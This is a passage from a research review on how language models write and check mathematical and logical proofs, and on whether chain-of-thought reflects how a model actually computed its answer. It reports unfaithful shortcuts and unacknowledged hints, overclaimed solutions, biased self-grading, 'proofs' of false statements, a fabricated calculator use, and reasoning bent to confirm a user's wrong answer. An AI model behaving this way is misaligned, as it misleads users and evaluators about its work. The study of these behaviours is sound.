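Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that models are considerably better at finding a proof than at writing it out by the rules. This seems right for the easy task, since a proof that passes after small repairs must have had a workable plan. But even on that task, the plan was sometimes wrong. One exercise asked for a proof of "A and C" from premises that included "not C, or A". The hard part is proving A, and the way to do it is to assume "not A" and derive a contradiction. GPT-5 proved "if A then C", which is simple, and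 tried to prove A merely by splitting "not C, or A" into cases. In the first case it had only "not C", which doesn't give A, but its proof stated A anyway, an error that correcting the notation could not fix.

In the stronger models, the first error remaining after repairs was more often a logical one. The checker's categories match the list above fairly well. It reports a missing premise when a step uses a statement that isn't available at that point, and a wrong conclusion when a proof ends with a statement other than its goal. In an example of an invalid rule, Grok-4 misapplied the rule that "if B then A" and "not A" imply "not B". It tried to apply the rule to "if B then A" and "not B".

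### Where planning fails too

The hard families are 300 problems that encode puzzles from logic and combinatorics, such as colouring a network with three colours or fitting too many pigeons into too few holes. Detailed NDL proofs of these would be very long, so models use a simpler language with one kind of step. They may write "p from" followed by at most five available statements, and a program tests whether p really follows. (The limit of five is there because, before it existed, OpenAI's models had tried to prove the goal in one line by citing every premise.)

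This language has no rule names to confuse, so strict and lenient scores are close. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% on the strict measure and 72% on the lenient one. Badly written steps therefore explain much less of the failure here.

Accuracy varied widely between families. The best models solved nearly all the problems made of a long chain of "if" statements. In the hardest family, the formulas describe a network in which some points must have at least half of their connections switched on and others at most half, and these requirements can't both be met. No model proved this for even 40% of the problems, though they are no larger than those in the easier families. A person who saw the network could find the contradiction by counting, but the formulas contain no numbers, and no small group of them is contradictory on its own.

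Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes worked out the puzzle that the formulas encoded. In more than a dozen of the 70 colouring problems, it recognised that the letters came in groups of three, one group for each point of a network. In one of these, it found four points that were all connected to each other, so three colours weren't enough, and it built its proof around them. This is sophisticated planning, which is hard to describe as matching surface cues.

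Some failures contained no faulty step. o3 often returned an empty proof, in one case with a note that the problem was too complex. GPT-5.2 declared one valid argument invalid and offered a supposed counterexample.

The last column of the table shows results for the Hilbert calculus, a much older kind of proof system with three axiom patterns, modus ponens, and no temporary assumptions. Most of the 200 problems come from the same source as the easy task and are shorter on average, yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14%, compared with 99% on the easy task. Only two of the ten leading models proved "if A, then not not A", Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9 lines and GPT-5.2 in 25. On 50 longer problems sampled directly from the easy task, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved six, GPT-5.2 three, and Gemini 3 Pro one. The other five models tested on these problems proved none.

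The models presumably still knew that these conclusions follow but could not derive them with these tools. People also find the Hilbert calculus hard, so the result does not point to a weakness unique to language models, but it does suggest that the planning ability seen in the easy task is tied to a familiar style of proof.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou say they chose proof writing because no standard algorithm exists for it. This claim is slightly too strong for propositional logic. In natural deduction, a solver can always split into cases on every propositional letter and work through all the assignments. But the number of assignments doubles with each letter, so a model has to find the problem's structure to write a short proof.

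### Rejecting one's own steps

Some of the errors were very simple. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro affirmed the consequent, inferring A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10". When Arkoudas and Batzoglou showed each model its step in isolation and asked whether it was valid, the model answered no and gave a correct counterexample.

They repeated this for nine of the strongest models. From every proof in the hard families with an invalid step, they took one such step and asked the model that had written it whether it was valid. The models rejected all 928 steps. The models also rated the questions as easy, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5. A model that always said no would also have scored 100%, but it wouldn't have produced the right counterexamples.

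To measure this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define an Epistemic Stability Index. If f is the share of a model's proofs that contain at least one step the model rejects in isolation, then

```
ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6
```

The index is 1 when no proof contains such a step and 0 when every proof does. The default value of 5 makes small amounts of inconsistency count heavily.

| Model | Proofs with a rejected step (of 300) | Share | ESI |
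|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

The chance that one of GPT-5.2's proofs conflicts with its own judgements is 58 in 300, or 19%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou mistakenly read the model's index of 0.62 as a probability, which would make the chance nearly 40%, but the index uses a logarithm, which changes the scale. The share of proofs that conflict is easier to interpret than the index. Only two of the nine models contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs.

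The index also rewards giving up, because an empty proof contains no invalid steps and a model that attempted nothing would score a perfect 1. This probably inflates o3's index, which is better than Claude Opus 4.5's even though o3 solved only 22% of these problems and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 44%.

### Having a rule and applying it

These models could use the right rule on a single step but didn't use it while writing a long proof, so their errors don't seem to come from never having learned the rule. A student who believes that affirming the consequent is valid, by contrast, will defend the step when asked about it.

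Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute this partly to the architecture. A subroutine in an ordinary program receives only its own inputs, but a transformer evaluates each step with the whole proof in its context, so irrelevant text can interfere. Raju and Netrapalli similarly explain errors in arithmetic by a small amount of attention going to the wrong tokens.

Some of the errors could be simple misreadings. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and cited premise 16, "if A4 then A10", but the inference is valid from premise 15, "if not A4, then not A10". If the model mixed up the two premises, its apparent fallacy was a citation error. This doesn't explain the inference of A15 from "A16 or A15".

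Another possibility is that the models had no proof and wrote invalid steps to fill the gap. A model without a proof still has to write something, and a line that asserts what the proof needs is a likely continuation. The distribution of errors gives this some support. By a rough count, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,659 invalid steps in only 91 proofs, or about 18 per faulty proof, whereas isolated slips would be spread more evenly. However, some of the 18 may result from earlier errors in the same proof, and GPT-5.2 averaged only two or three. Showing a model the same step with more and more of the surrounding proof could help to distinguish this explanation from interference.

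The result suggests asking the model about every step separately to catch errors. This might work well, but the 928 steps were all invalid, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would reject a valid one. In a related ProofGrid task, models had to check 300 complete proofs, 53 of which contained a planted error. The proofs were typically about 70 lines long. GPT-5.2 located the faulty line in 64% of the bad proofs and wrongly rejected about 12% of the good ones. A model that rejects every invalid step when shown them one at a time can evidently still miss one in a long proof.

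### Translating ordinary reasoning into logic

Most written reasoning is in ordinary language, and no program can read it as reliably as it reads NDL. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe a system called MATP that tries to bridge the gap:

1. A language model translates the premises, the conclusion and every reasoning step into first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with "all" and "some".
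2. An automated theorem prover tests whether each step follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither.
3. The system searches the correct steps for a set that establishes the conclusion.
4. It classifies the whole solution by whether the answer is right, whether the steps are right, and whether they add up to a proof.

In one example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both reached the right conclusion on a logic puzzle. GPT-4o's steps formed a proof. GPT-3.5's text read smoothly throughout, but two of its steps brought in unsupported information and another contradicted the premises.

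Zheng and colleagues applied MATP to 10,830 solutions by ten models. At evaluating individual steps, it scored more than 42 points higher on macro F1, a combined measure of accuracy, than language models simply prompted to do so. Reasoning models wrote more coherent solutions than general models, even when the two groups' answers were about equally accurate.

Translation errors caused most of MATP's failures. The translation was over 99% accurate on the two collections with simple sentences and less accurate on a third with more natural English. MATP also repeats a translation when the prover's result for the conclusion differs from the known answer. This is reasonable for evaluating models on a benchmark, but a user with a new question has no known answer to compare with.

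MATP's test also differs slightly from validity as defined above, because it checks whether each step follows from the original premises rather than from the lines the solver cited. In the proof about determinants, suppose a solver writes "if E then Z, therefore Z". The inference is invalid because the solver never establishes E. But Z does follow from the four premises together, so the prover would mark the step as correct. An omitted case can go undetected for the same reason. MATP is therefore better at catching false or unsupported statements than invalid reasoning for true ones.

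### Sound steps, wrong destination

Checking each step individually misses solutions whose steps are sound but don't lead to the answer. Chu, Damm and colleagues studied this problem in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), using questions about people, places and films that require combining several facts from supplied texts. They call a solution *locally sound* if the texts and earlier steps support each step, and *globally sufficient* if the steps address the question and establish the model's submitted answer.

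One question asked which film, *Moonstruck* or *Please Give*, had the director who was born first. Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that *Moonstruck*'s director, Norman Jewison, was born in 1926 and that *Please Give*'s director, Nicole Holofcener, was born in 1960. It also correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

Chu and colleagues collected 2,598 solutions from three small open models. Two people judged each solution independently, and a third settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 79% were locally sound and 88% were globally sufficient. In 145 cases, every step was sound but the whole was insufficient. In 69 of these, the model established the right answer but then submitted a different one, as in the film example. In another 51 it pursued the wrong goal, and in 25 it stopped too early. These 145 cases made up nearly half of all the insufficient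 solutions, though the share may differ in larger models.

Automatic checkers that compare claims with the source texts unsurprisingly missed most of the 145 failed solutions that contained no unsupported steps. With settings that wrongly flagged at most 5% of good solutions, the best of three such checkers caught 11% of the 145, compared with 41% of the solutions that did contain an unsupported step. Separate judges did better when they looked for a specific failure. One compared the reasoning with the question and caught two thirds of the solutions that had pursued the wrong target. Another checked whether the reasoning, taken as true, established the submitted answer, and caught 57% of the cases where the model had proved one answer and given another. This second check is much easier for a formal checker, which only has to compare the last line of the proof with the stated goal.

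## Correct answers with invalid derivations

In the film example, the model reasoned correctly and then submitted the wrong answer. Models also sometimes submit the right answer after steps that don't establish it. This error is easier to miss because an answer key contains only the final answer, so a derivation that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes gets full marks. A person or another model has to read the steps to find invalid derivations, and either can make mistakes.

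### Testing two cases

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give a simple example. The task is to find the largest constant C for which this always holds, where a, b and c are not negative and no denominator is zero:

```
(a/(b+c))² + b/(c+a) + (c/(a+b))² ≥ C
```

The solution first tries a = b = c, where the left side is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1. It then tries a = 0 and b = c = 1, where the left side is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. It concludes that the minimum is 1, so C = 1.

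This is the right constant, but the two cases show only that C can't be more than 1. The left side could still be less than 1 for some other a, b and c. A valid proof has to rule this out. If x, y and z are the three fractions, then x² is at least x − 1/4, because (x − 1/2)² is never negative, and the same goes for z. The left side is therefore at least x + y + z − 1/2. By Nesbitt's inequality, x + y + z is at least 3/2, so the left side is at least 1.

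If the middle term is doubled, the same two tests give 3/2 and 3, which suggests that C = 3/2. But a = c = 2 and b = 1 gives 4/9 + 1/2 + 4/9, or about 1.39, which is below 3/2. Testing equal values is still a good heuristic and often produces the answer in the key, because many contest inequalities reach their extreme value when the variables are equal.

A derivation can fall short in different ways. The proof above has a *gap* because it cites Nesbitt's inequality without proving it, but an expert could fill the gap and most graders would accept the proof. A *false step* is more serious. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) show a solution in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the infinite sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … the value −2. The formula it used works only when the terms shrink, yet the solution ended with the correct answer, 17/21.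 The solution that tested two cases has no false calculation and reaches a true conclusion, but it presents a *guess as a proof*.

### IneqMath

Sheng and colleagues built a benchmark, IneqMath, to measure how often models reach correct answers through invalid derivations. It turns the proof of an inequality into a question with a checkable answer. For example, a + b ≥ 2√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. As a *bound* problem, this becomes a question about the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds, and the answer is 2. As a *relation* problem, it becomes a question about which symbol belongs between a + b and 2√(ab), with a choice of ≤, ≥, =, <, > or "none of the above". A full solution needs much the same argument as the original proof, but a solver can also guess. Always choosing the most common option gets 26% of the relation problems right.

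The test set has 200 new problems by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or people of similar ability. One language model compares the final answer with the key and accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Four other judges, also based on language models, each look for one kind of flaw in the steps:

- The *toy case* judge looks for general conclusions that rest only on particular values or extreme cases.
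- The *logical gap* judge looks for important claims without support, such as "a numerical check confirms" with no check shown.
- The *approximation* judge looks for rounded numbers in place of exact ones.
- The *computation* judge extracts numerical equations and writes code to check them.

A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five judges. Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models, which scored much lower overall than on answers alone. Grok 3 mini had the largest drop, 65.5 percentage points, from 71.5% on answers alone to 6.0% overall. OpenAI's o1 fell from 62.5% to 8.0%. On average, the judges found logical gaps in 85% of solutions, toy cases in 60%, improper approximations in 27% and miscalculations in 7%.

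The official IneqMath leaderboard has some better results. These are its figures as of February 2026, when the newest models on it dated from August 2025:

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 66.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 72.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.0% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% |

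Grok 4 has the highest final-answer score on the leaderboard, but its written solutions almost never passed, and it ranks 21st overall.

Part of Grok 4's low score may come from how it writes up its solutions. The judges found logical gaps in 86% of them but miscalculations in only 3.5%. A model that prints only a brief summary of its hidden reasoning could get such results even if that reasoning was sound. IneqMath therefore measures whether the written solution justifies the answer, and a low score doesn't show that the model guessed.

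The limit on output length also matters. With 10,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7% of the problems correctly, presumably because it often reached the limit before finishing. With 30,000, it answered 68% correctly, and its overall score was 43.5%. But o1 stayed at about 8% regardless of the limit.

### How reliable are the step judges?

Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. The final-answer judge matched the human labels 100% of the time, the logical gap and approximation judges 96%, the toy case judge 91% and the computation judge 71%. A single model that judged whole solutions at once matched them poorly, so using separate judges helped.

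The paper gives each judge's precision and recall, from which one can work out how many errors of each type the judge made. If a "positive" result means that a solution passed, which fits how rarely the computation judge fails a solution, then each of the four step judges wrongly failed only one sound solution. The computation judge, however, passed about 22 of the 32 solutions in which people had found a miscalculation. The judges were thus mostly too lenient, so their mistakes can't explain a drop of 65 points. But these 80 solutions were to easier problems than those in the test, and the judges may do worse on the harder ones.

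In one of its mistakes, the toy case judge accepted a partial argument as a general method. The problem was to find the largest C for which an inequality holds for all non-negative a, b and c. The solution replaced all three variables with t, used calculus to minimize the resulting expression, and answered C = 4. This argument covers only the cases where a, b and c are equal.

The rules can also be too strict. In another example, a solver needs to show that a sum is more than 114. The solution uses rounded cosines and gets about 114.7. The exact value is about 114.63, so the claim is true, and an expert could repair the argument by adding a bound on the rounding error, but the approximation judge rejects the solution. IneqMath's overall score treats this repairable gap the same as a false step or a guess, so it doesn't show how common each of them is.

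### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for guesses and false steps that a solution presents as sound reasoning, which they call *unfaithful illogical shortcuts*. In such a shortcut, a model uses a clearly illogical step to jump to a correct but unjustified answer. The model doesn't acknowledge the problem in its solution, but it classifies the step as illogical when asked in a separate conversation.

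The problems came from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They started with 326 problems and kept the 215 whose answers are hard to guess, which excluded yes-or-no questions.
2. They kept only solutions with the correct answer.
3. They used a language model to split each solution into steps and identify the ones that led to the answer.
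4. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet eight yes-or-no questions about a step, such as whether it makes an obviously invalid deduction, whether the other steps would be enough without it, and whether the solution later admits the mistake.
5. When all eight answers fitted a shortcut, they reviewed the solution by hand.

One example comes from the 2024 contest, which took place after the training data of these models ended. The problem asks for every positive whole number n for which positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

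```
2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that n = 1 works, since 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 4 × 3. For n = 2, it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which makes the left side 14 and c² = 3.5, so no whole number c works. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there are no solutions for any n ≥ 2, and answered n = 1.

The answer is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. It covers only one pair of numbers for one value of n. A proof must cover every pair and every n, and a short one exists. We can first divide a, b and c by any factor they all share, so that no common factor remains. If n = 2, the remainders after division by 3 show that all three numbers are multiples of 3. If n is 3 or more, b must be even, then a, then c. In both cases the numbers still share a factor, which is a contradiction.

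The table shows how many correct solutions contained a confirmed shortcut. Those marked "thinking" are reasoning models.

| Model | Correct answers (of 215) | With a shortcut | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 8.7% |
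| QwQ 32B Preview, thinking | 115 | 1 | 2.4% |

The rates for the last two models appear to be calculated from each other's totals. The corrected rates would be 24% (10 out of 41) and less than 1% (1 out of 115), which makes the thinking models do even better by comparison. All the numbers are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds.

To test whether the shortcuts were isolated accidents, they also generated two new solutions for each of the 13 problems on which Claude without thinking had taken a shortcut. Of these 26 solutions, 17 (65%) contained a shortcut, compared with 18.8% originally. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the original rate covers only solutions with correct answers. Among the 13 new solutions with correct answers, five (38%) contained shortcuts. This still suggests that certain problems prompt shortcuts, perhaps because the answer is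 much easier to find than the proof, but the evidence is weaker than the 65% rate alone would suggest.

When the models judged their own solutions in a separate conversation, Claude found an illogical step in all 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts, but also in 40 of the other 56. Its judgements of individual steps are better evidence that it could usually recognise the bad ones, since it flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcut steps and only about 7% of the rest. The models tested on ProofGrid similarly rejected their own invalid inferences. DeepSeek V3 and the two Qwen models did not flag most of their shortcuts. The unflagged shortcuts don't meet the paper's own definition and may be ordinary mistakes.

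(The same paper reports that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with plausible reasons each time. This concerns what produced the answer more than whether the steps are valid.)

### Olympiad proofs in spring 2025

Both of these tests start from problems with a final answer, but olympiad problems often ask only for a proof, so graders have to read the whole solution. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They began testing within hours of the problems' release so that the first models tested could not have seen them in training.

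Each model tried every problem four times. The graders were four experts who had all been on a national IMO team or in the final round of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of seven, with partial credit for real progress.

The best model, the May version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0, although such models were already doing very well in contests that check only final answers.

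The most common first error was faulty logic. Some solutions described a crucial step as "trivial" or generalized a pattern from small cases without proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find. In one attempt, QwQ correctly derived that every even number satisfied a condition, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer.

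The models also claimed to have solved the problem in every attempt except two, in which o3 said it had no rigorous solution. A submitted proof was therefore almost no evidence of success, whereas one from a human contestant is some evidence, because contestants usually know when they have failed.

Petrov and colleagues then had three models grade the same proofs, using the marking scheme and a correct solution. Human graders gave o3-mini's proofs an average of 0.9 points, while o3-mini itself gave them 19.5. It gave QwQ's proofs 23.8, compared with 1.2 from the human graders. The most accurate of the three models, o4-mini, was biased towards its own developer's models. It gave OpenAI's four models about 8.5 points too many on average, and the other seven about 2.8 too many. Grading by o3-mini alone would have put the average score for the 11 models at about 45%, instead of about 11%.

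### From gold medals to perfect scores

The gold-medal scores of July 2025, mentioned in the first section, came from experimental systems by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each scored 35 out of 42 points. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its.

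Publicly available models soon caught up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the testing platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the March 2026 USAMO and that GPT-5.5, released the following month, scored 98.2%. The Putnam organisers also let the team enter AI solutions in the December 2025 contest. The official jury, which knew the solutions came from AI, gave 86% to a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 running in software designed for writing proofs, a score that would have placed it among the top three human participants.

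Model graders had improved as well. A jury of three models marked the 2026 USAMO proofs, and then people reviewed every solution.

| Proofs by | After human review | Jury of three | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

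The jury and GPT-5.4 came within a point of the final scores. The other two judges scored nearly perfect proofs accurately but overrated flawed ones, and Gemini scored Claude's proofs 19 points too high. The reviewers may have known the jury's marks when they checked the solutions, which would make the agreement look somewhat better than independent human grading would.

*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, solved all six problems at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai for a perfect score of 42. Huawei's system Celia also got full marks. *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had taken the exam, and had to submit solutions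 by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four other AI systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each.

### Do models only imitate proofs?

Results since spring 2025 show that some language models can prove hard theorems. At that time, it was reasonable to say that most models had learned only what a proof looks like, because their solutions had the right vocabulary and layout but expert graders gave them almost no marks. Later solutions earned full marks on six new olympiad problems. Text that only resembled a proof would not have earned them, because the graders were looking for the faults found in the earlier solutions.

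Imitation is not a defect if it reliably produces valid new proofs. The models learned from proofs that people wrote, so they may still be imitating, only better, but students learn that way too. We can't tell from the scores how the models find their proofs, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how it was found.

The old behaviour persists, however. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test called BrokenArXiv, which takes results from the abstracts of recent research papers and makes them false, for instance by reversing an implication. The test then prompts a model to prove the false statement. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it can't prove it. Another model grades the response, which is easy because it only has to check whether the response claims to give a proof.

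GPT-5.4 passed only 37.7% of the time, so it offered a "proof" of a false statement in more than 60% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 16.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.5%. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, so the problem may shrink further in newer models.

Models produce invalid proofs of false statements partly because a request for a proof implies that the statement is true. But a competent mathematician given the same request would normally get stuck and admit it. Contests don't test whether a model would do the same, because every statement they ask it to prove can be proved, and a model isn't penalized for assuming so. A proof by GPT-5.4 of an olympiad problem is therefore very likely to be valid, but the model may produce an invalid proof of an open conjecture simply because someone asked for one.

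## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A grader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. People also read a model's steps to learn how it reached its answer, but even valid steps may not show this, because the model could arrive at an answer first and write a sound derivation afterwards. Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

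In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a faithful explanation as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, without having to list every internal operation. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but concede that this isn't strictly necessary, because a model can itself reason badly. It seems clearer to treat soundness and faithfulness separately, since an accurate report of bad reasoning is faithful and very useful to anyone looking for the mistake.

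### Four combinations

The fraction 16/64 can illustrate every combination of validity and faithfulness:

| | The step led to the answer | The answer was already settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid step** | *Valid and faithful.* The model divides 16 and 64 by 16 and gets 1/4 from this. | *Valid but added afterwards.* The model recalls that 16/64 is 1/4, then writes the division by 16 to support it. |
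| **Invalid step** | *Invalid but causal.* The model strikes out the two sixes and reads off 1/4. | *Invalid and idle.* The model recalls 1/4, then writes that the sixes cancel. |

Within each row, the model prints the same text in both columns, so reading more carefully won't tell them apart. A researcher can instead change the written line to give 1/5. If the model still answers 1/4, the line probably had little influence. The researcher can also try a new question, such as 13/39, which a model that really strikes out digits will wrongly answer with 1/9.

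### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this difference inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same kind of attribution graph that contradicted the model's account of how it added 36 and 59. They compared three pieces of written reasoning.

One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows the model computing the square root of 64, so the written step matches the calculation.

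Another problem required cos(23423). To work this out by hand, you would subtract 3,727 full turns, which leaves about 5.57 radians, and then find the cosine of that angle, about 0.755. The model can't do this directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gave a number. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

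In the last case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5 and writing the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 gives 4, so the solution appears to confirm the user's answer, although the true product is about 3.8.

The researchers tested the backward route by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing the group for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning ended at whatever number the user suggested, even when the researchers changed that number. When they added suggestions to the square root problem, its reasoning included a little second-guessing but always reached the correct answer.

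This is strong evidence that the suggestion produced the 0.8. The evidence that the model guessed in the calculator case is weaker, because it rests on finding no calculation in the graphs, which miss part of the model's activity. The guess might draw on the fact that the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers had a clear idea of what they would find in these prompts, so the prompts are a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs.

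### Carries in Olmo-3

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied two-, four- and six-digit addition problems in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The model's developers released versions from successive stages of training. They first trained it on example answers (the imitation version), then to favour better answers over worse ones (the preference version), and finally by reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check (the final version).

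Addition suits this kind of study because the researcher knows every carry in advance. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted whether a carry entered a given column with 71% accuracy in the imitation version and 74% in the final version. Always choosing the more common case would score 57%. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probes scored only 57% and 61%. So the carry is partly readable, to about the same degree before and after reinforcement learning.

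Dalton then tried to change the carry. In 1234 + 2153 = 3387, no carry enters the tens column. If the model relies on an internal record of that carry, switching that record on should change only the tens digit, giving 3397. A trained procedure searched for the part of the model's activity that represents the carry and swapped it between problems with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, this gave exactly the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the imitation version and eight (12.5%) in the final version. The swapped part covered about half of the activity's dimensions, so the change was large enough to matter. Copying activity directly from one problem to another never gave the predicted answer, and pushing activity in the direction found by the probes had no measurable effect.

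### Why a readable carry need not be a used one

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of a network's activations with a threshold. If the activations represent the ones digits by their size, the weighted sum can add those digits, so the probe can predict the carry even if the model never computes it.

The model might also compute the carry but keep it in several places, so that changing one copy leaves the others intact. Or it might encode the carry in a more complicated way than these methods can isolate. Dalton's experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they don't show that models never use readable carries. In Qwen3-4B, as described earlier, shifting the activity towards a higher carry did change the digit the model wrote.

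### What the written carries did

The text influenced the answer much more clearly than the internal carries did. Dalton gave each version reasoning written by the others and let it finish the answer. On 77 problems, all three versions were more accurate with reasoning from the final version than with reasoning from the earlier ones. Given the same text, they did about equally well, so later training seems to have improved how the model writes the steps more than how it uses them.

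A separate test on 100 shorter problems suggests a simple reason. The table shows how often a version answered correctly when given all the reasoning before the final answer.

| Reasoning written by | Writer's own score | Imitation version continues | Final version continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation version | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| Final version | 97% | 96% | 95% |

The scores are close to the writer's, as expected if the models simply followed the text. But the text may already contain the total, in which case the models only had to copy it.

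Without any written reasoning, the imitation version still got 99% of the same problems right and the final version 98%. On ten problems that both versions could solve unaided, the imitation version had written reasoning with a wrong answer. When given that reasoning, the imitation version repeated the wrong answer on all ten and the final version on seven. Written steps can therefore determine a model's answer even when it could solve the problem without them.

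To find out which lines mattered, Dalton prevented later tokens from attending to a chosen line and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Blocking a line that adds an incoming carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", changed the predictions more in the preference and final versions than in the imitation version.

The effect on answers is less clear. When the models had to continue writing, blocking a line that stated a carry lowered accuracy little more than blocking a random line, perhaps because the line before it often states the same carry. Blocking both lines lowered the final version's accuracy from 92.9% to 53.6%, while blocking a random pair lowered it to 78.6%. But blocking both lines lowered the imitation version's accuracy about as much, from 92.9% to 57.1%, and blocking a random pair lowered it by only a few points. So later training made the model's predictions more sensitive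 to written carries but did not clearly make its answers more dependent on them. Greater sensitivity doesn't guarantee better answers either, since the preference version was no more accurate with written reasoning than without it.

These results come from one small model. Dalton excluded unfinished responses, which removed many of the final version's longer problems, including 48 of the 64 six-digit problems meant for testing the probes.

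### The case against written reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning can't count as an explanation without further checks. A transformer computes along many overlapping paths at once, and a single line of text can describe only some of them. In one experiment they cite, deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of √144 did not change the model's answer of 12, presumably because it could reach 12 in other ways.

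They also cite tests in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestion influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They see the illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems as another sign that answers can come from something other than the written steps.

Researchers used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. It labeled 21.7% of the papers, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as relying on the written steps as an account of the model's computation, for their method or for safety. This is a practical concern because a doctor who reads a plausible justification for a diagnosis may not learn that the model relied on an irrelevant feature of the scan.

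Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. Let the old steps be those that a model writes without the hint, and the new steps those that it writes with it. If P is the probability of the hinted answer, then

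```
direct effect    = P(hint, old steps)    − P(no hint, old steps)
indirect effect  = P(no hint, new steps) − P(no hint, old steps)
```

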